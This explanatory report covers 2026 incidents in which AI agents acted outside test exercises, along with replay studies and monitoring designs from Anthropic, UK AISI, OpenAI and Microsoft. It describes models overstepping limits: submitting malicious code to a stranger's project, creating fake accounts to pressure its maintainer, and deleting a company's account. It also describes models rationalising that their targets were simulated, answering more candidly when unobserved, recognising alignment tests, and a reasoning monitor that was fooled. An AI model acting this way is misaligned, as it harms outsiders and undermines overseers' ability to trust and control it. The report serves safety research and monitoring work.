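Anthropic changed its view partly because of a test in which it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. The model could interpret the evidence correctly but seldom did so while it had a task to finish.

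Anthropic then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan. When researchers added signs that the internet was real, the model said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time with or without those signs.

In a separate incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately turned on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026)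 reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case with simulated results in place of the internet. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 carry on or asked it about the maintainer.

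With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm someone.

Instructions changed the models' behavior much more than facts about the targets did. When the researchers added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 runs. Anthropic found a similar pattern with Opus 4.7, which took some action against the real company in 69% of unedited replays. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and a direct prohibition from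 the person running the test cut it to zero. Both models seem to have responded more to whether they had permission than to whether their targets were real.

The effect of an instruction can fade quickly, though. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since. This may also explain why the 16 facts had so little effect in AISI's replay, while a single blunt statement that the server was on the public internet kept Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route in Anthropic's. The 16 facts were part of a long summary, whereas the statement was in the latest result the model had received.

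The models' explanations were poor evidence too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for AI coding tools in the maintainer's project in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes argued that a proper exercise would never let it attack a stranger, so the maintainer must be simulated. All 15 arguments favoured continuing, whereas ordinary confusion would probably have produced some mistakes that favoured stopping.

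The models' answers also depended on how they were questioned. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to Anthropic's follow-up questions, but in 27% when told that the operators wouldn't read them. Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it had permission to enter the real company's system, but when Anthropic asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

The cause of the biased reasoning is uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks, and so favours reasoning that lets them finish, but they had no access to the training process. Anthropic had access and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in its training records but didn't become more common as training went on, which is some evidence against that explanation. Both investigations relied on AI models to classify most of the results, and AISI's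 covered only hacking exercises.

### Why a monitor can't wait for the outcome

Even if stated intent is weak evidence, a developer who waits to judge agents by their results may discover harm too late to undo it. A shop can wait for chargebacks because a bank can reverse a payment, but once a program has run on fifteen machines, nobody can undo that. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but the model already had the login details by then. Opus 4.7 deleted an account belonging to a company that did not know a test was under way.

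Developers may also learn of the harm late. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August. UK AISI was faster once it noticed a problem. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident about an hour later. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the year's incidents had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents.

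Results also depend on luck. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines that installed the package belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them for malicious code. If ordinary programmers had installed it first, the same conduct would have done much more damage.

Järviniemi and colleagues found another way results can mislead. They put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also recorded the main reason stated in each model's reasoning when it did not try.

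| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

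GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 had equally safe outcomes, but GPT-5.5 sometimes built and tested attacks on outsiders, and mostly stopped because it couldn't get them to work. A more capable model that behaved the same way might have succeeded.

A monitor therefore has to judge an action before it takes effect, by inferring its purpose. Anthropic tested several of its safeguards on records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. A monitor that read the models' reasoning after the event caught two of them but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic already knew what had gone wrong, so the test doesn't show how well the new monitors would recognise other kinds of misconduct.

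The actions alone wouldn't have been enough either. Publishing a package on PyPI is routine for an agent whose user has asked it to release software. The monitor needs the agent's instructions to tell that case from an attack, and it needs some idea of who could be affected. The agent's reasoning is still useful as one-sided evidence. The monitor should stop an agent that writes that its next step would be a real attack, but it should look for confirmation elsewhere if the agent writes that the target is only simulated. Using the reasoning this way works only as long as models write down what they are doing, and Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra relies less on written reasoning than earlier models did.

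Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers, which check for misuse by users, would also have blocked all three incidents, since an attack looks much the same whether the user or the model thought of it. The testers had switched such classifiers off to measure what the models could do. Organisations in Project Glasswing also work without them, so they avoid unwanted refusals but lose some protection against the model's own mistakes.

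### A bad request and a bad result

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks on an agent from misconduct by the agent, which a monitor that counts suspicious requests can easily confuse. The paper uses the term "intent drift" for behaviour that breaks the limits set for an agent, regardless of instructions from the user or a web page. An agent that receives a malicious request and refuses it hasn't drifted.

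| | The agent keeps to its purpose | The agent goes outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | It finishes an exercise on the permitted machines | It attacks a stranger's project to finish the exercise |
| Harmful request | It refuses to help with a break-in | It helps with the break-in |

A developer's response should depend on whether the problem lies with the user or the agent. If an agent refuses to help with a break-in, the developer may want to investigate the user but has no reason to distrust the agent. If an agent attacks strangers during a legitimate exercise, the user has done nothing wrong, and the developer should examine the model.

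To detect drift, Copty and colleagues at Microsoft first write a profile of the particular agent, covering its purpose, its permitted tasks, tools and data, and the things it must never do. They base the profile on the company's policies, the agent's role and its developer's settings, in that order of priority. They don't use the user's request, so a user can't widen the limits by asking. The monitor then checks each action in context against the profile, and a single violation counts as drift.

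Comparing an agent's conduct with its written purpose makes intent much easier to judge, because the monitor doesn't have to infer the model's hidden goals. For example, a security agent may analyse a malicious prompt, but a travel agent that followed the same prompt would be acting outside its purpose.

The researchers tested the method on 887 requests to 35 agents, which a detector had to sort into legitimate, out of scope, abusive and malicious. On a measure that gives each category equal weight, the detector scored 45% with the agents' ordinary settings as context and 79% with profiles. Nearly all the difficulty had been with out-of-scope requests, which were innocent but not the agent's job. The score for these rose from 8% to 76%.

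They also tested it on more than 10,000 completed runs from AgentDojo, an existing set of tests in which the state of the simulated environment shows whether an attack worked. Given one run that went wrong and one that didn't, the detector with profiles would rank them correctly 94.9% of the time, compared with 89.7% with the ordinary settings and 84.3% with no context. The improvement is smaller than on the researchers' own test, but it is better evidence because they didn't write the AgentDojo tests.

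A profile can enforce only limits that somebody has written down. The instructions for Anthropic's exercises didn't specify which systems were allowed, so a profile based on them might not have ruled out PyPI. A company-wide rule against accessing outside systems would have ruled it out.

### What OpenAI says it monitors

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring, used in sequence. Probes look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, a second model reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent examines suspicious cases, and an automated investigation follows. People then decide how to respond. The system covers OpenAI's internal agents, every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and every run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which such models practise tasks for rewards.

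This order makes sense because a probe adds little work to what the model is already doing, whereas an investigation might take an agent many steps. Websites similarly run simple checks on every request and save puzzles for a few. Probes also don't depend on what the model writes, which is particularly useful after the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic found some evidence in Mythos 5's internal activity that the model had doubts it didn't express, but considers that evidence weak.

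OpenAI tests the monitor on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits samples of current traffic and has people try to get past it. It has also restricted what agents can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. That is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes hours, as Mythos 5's did, but an agent can delete an account in less than a second. The monitor therefore has to approve such actions before they happen.

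In March, Ellis (2026) reported in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system had raised about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of agent runs, and none at the highest level. It is impossible to tell from these counts alone whether serious misconduct was very rare or the monitor missed it.

Comparisons between models have a similar problem, because the ranking can depend on the test. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's simulated exercises, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs and Sol in 7%. Both results can be right, because everyday coding presents fewer occasions to break rules than a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A developer that looked only at the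 coding tasks would have thought Astra the safer model in general. Astra also stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its results were fabricated, so it may behave differently on the real internet.

### What carries over from the web

Giving each agent its own identity makes even more sense inside an AI lab than on the web. A developer can issue separate credentials for every run, limit them to the task and cancel them without disturbing other work. The developer also avoids most of the privacy problem that stable pseudonyms create for shoppers, because it already knows which agents it is running.

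Reputation is less useful for judging AI agents than for judging people. A developer may run thousands of copies of one model, and misconduct by one copy is a warning about all of them. A model's good conduct is also weaker evidence than a person's. Mythos 5 could give a sensible answer about an attack and then carry it out, so a long record of harmless office work doesn't show how a model will act when it has no permitted way left to reach a goal.

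Graded responses work well for developers, who have gentler options than a website does. They can remind an agent of its limits just before a risky step, which is when Anthropic found reminders most effective. However, a reminder that fails one time in ten isn't enough to protect something irreplaceable. Developers can also give the agent a way to stop. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model lost its assigned target when the test machine shut down, and it then attacked neighbouring systems. When researchers replayed the incident and told the model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it did so every time within four steps. In another incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its exercise, but a fault in the test software stopped the command from working.

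A false alarm does less harm to a developer than to a shop, because a shop's customer may leave, while a developer's agent will wait for approval. If a pause wastes $20 of work and an attack on an outsider would cost $100,000, the earlier formula justifies a pause whenever the risk is above 0.02%. However, people have time to review only so many alerts. When Anthropic searched 481 million records for incidents like the ones it had found, a first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million. That was too many for staff to read, so Claude read them and found only the four incidents already known. But the Mythos 5 case shows that a model used to check another can accept the same bad arguments.

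Stripe lets a few suspicious payments through to learn how often its fraud detector is wrong, and accepts the loss. An AI developer can't test its monitor this way, because that would mean letting a suspected attack on a stranger go ahead. It can replay the case in a simulation, as Anthropic and AISI did, but models increasingly recognise that they are in one. Opus 5.5 never attacked anyone in AISI's replays, but its reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test more often than the reasoning of earlier Claude models did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement would last outside the test.
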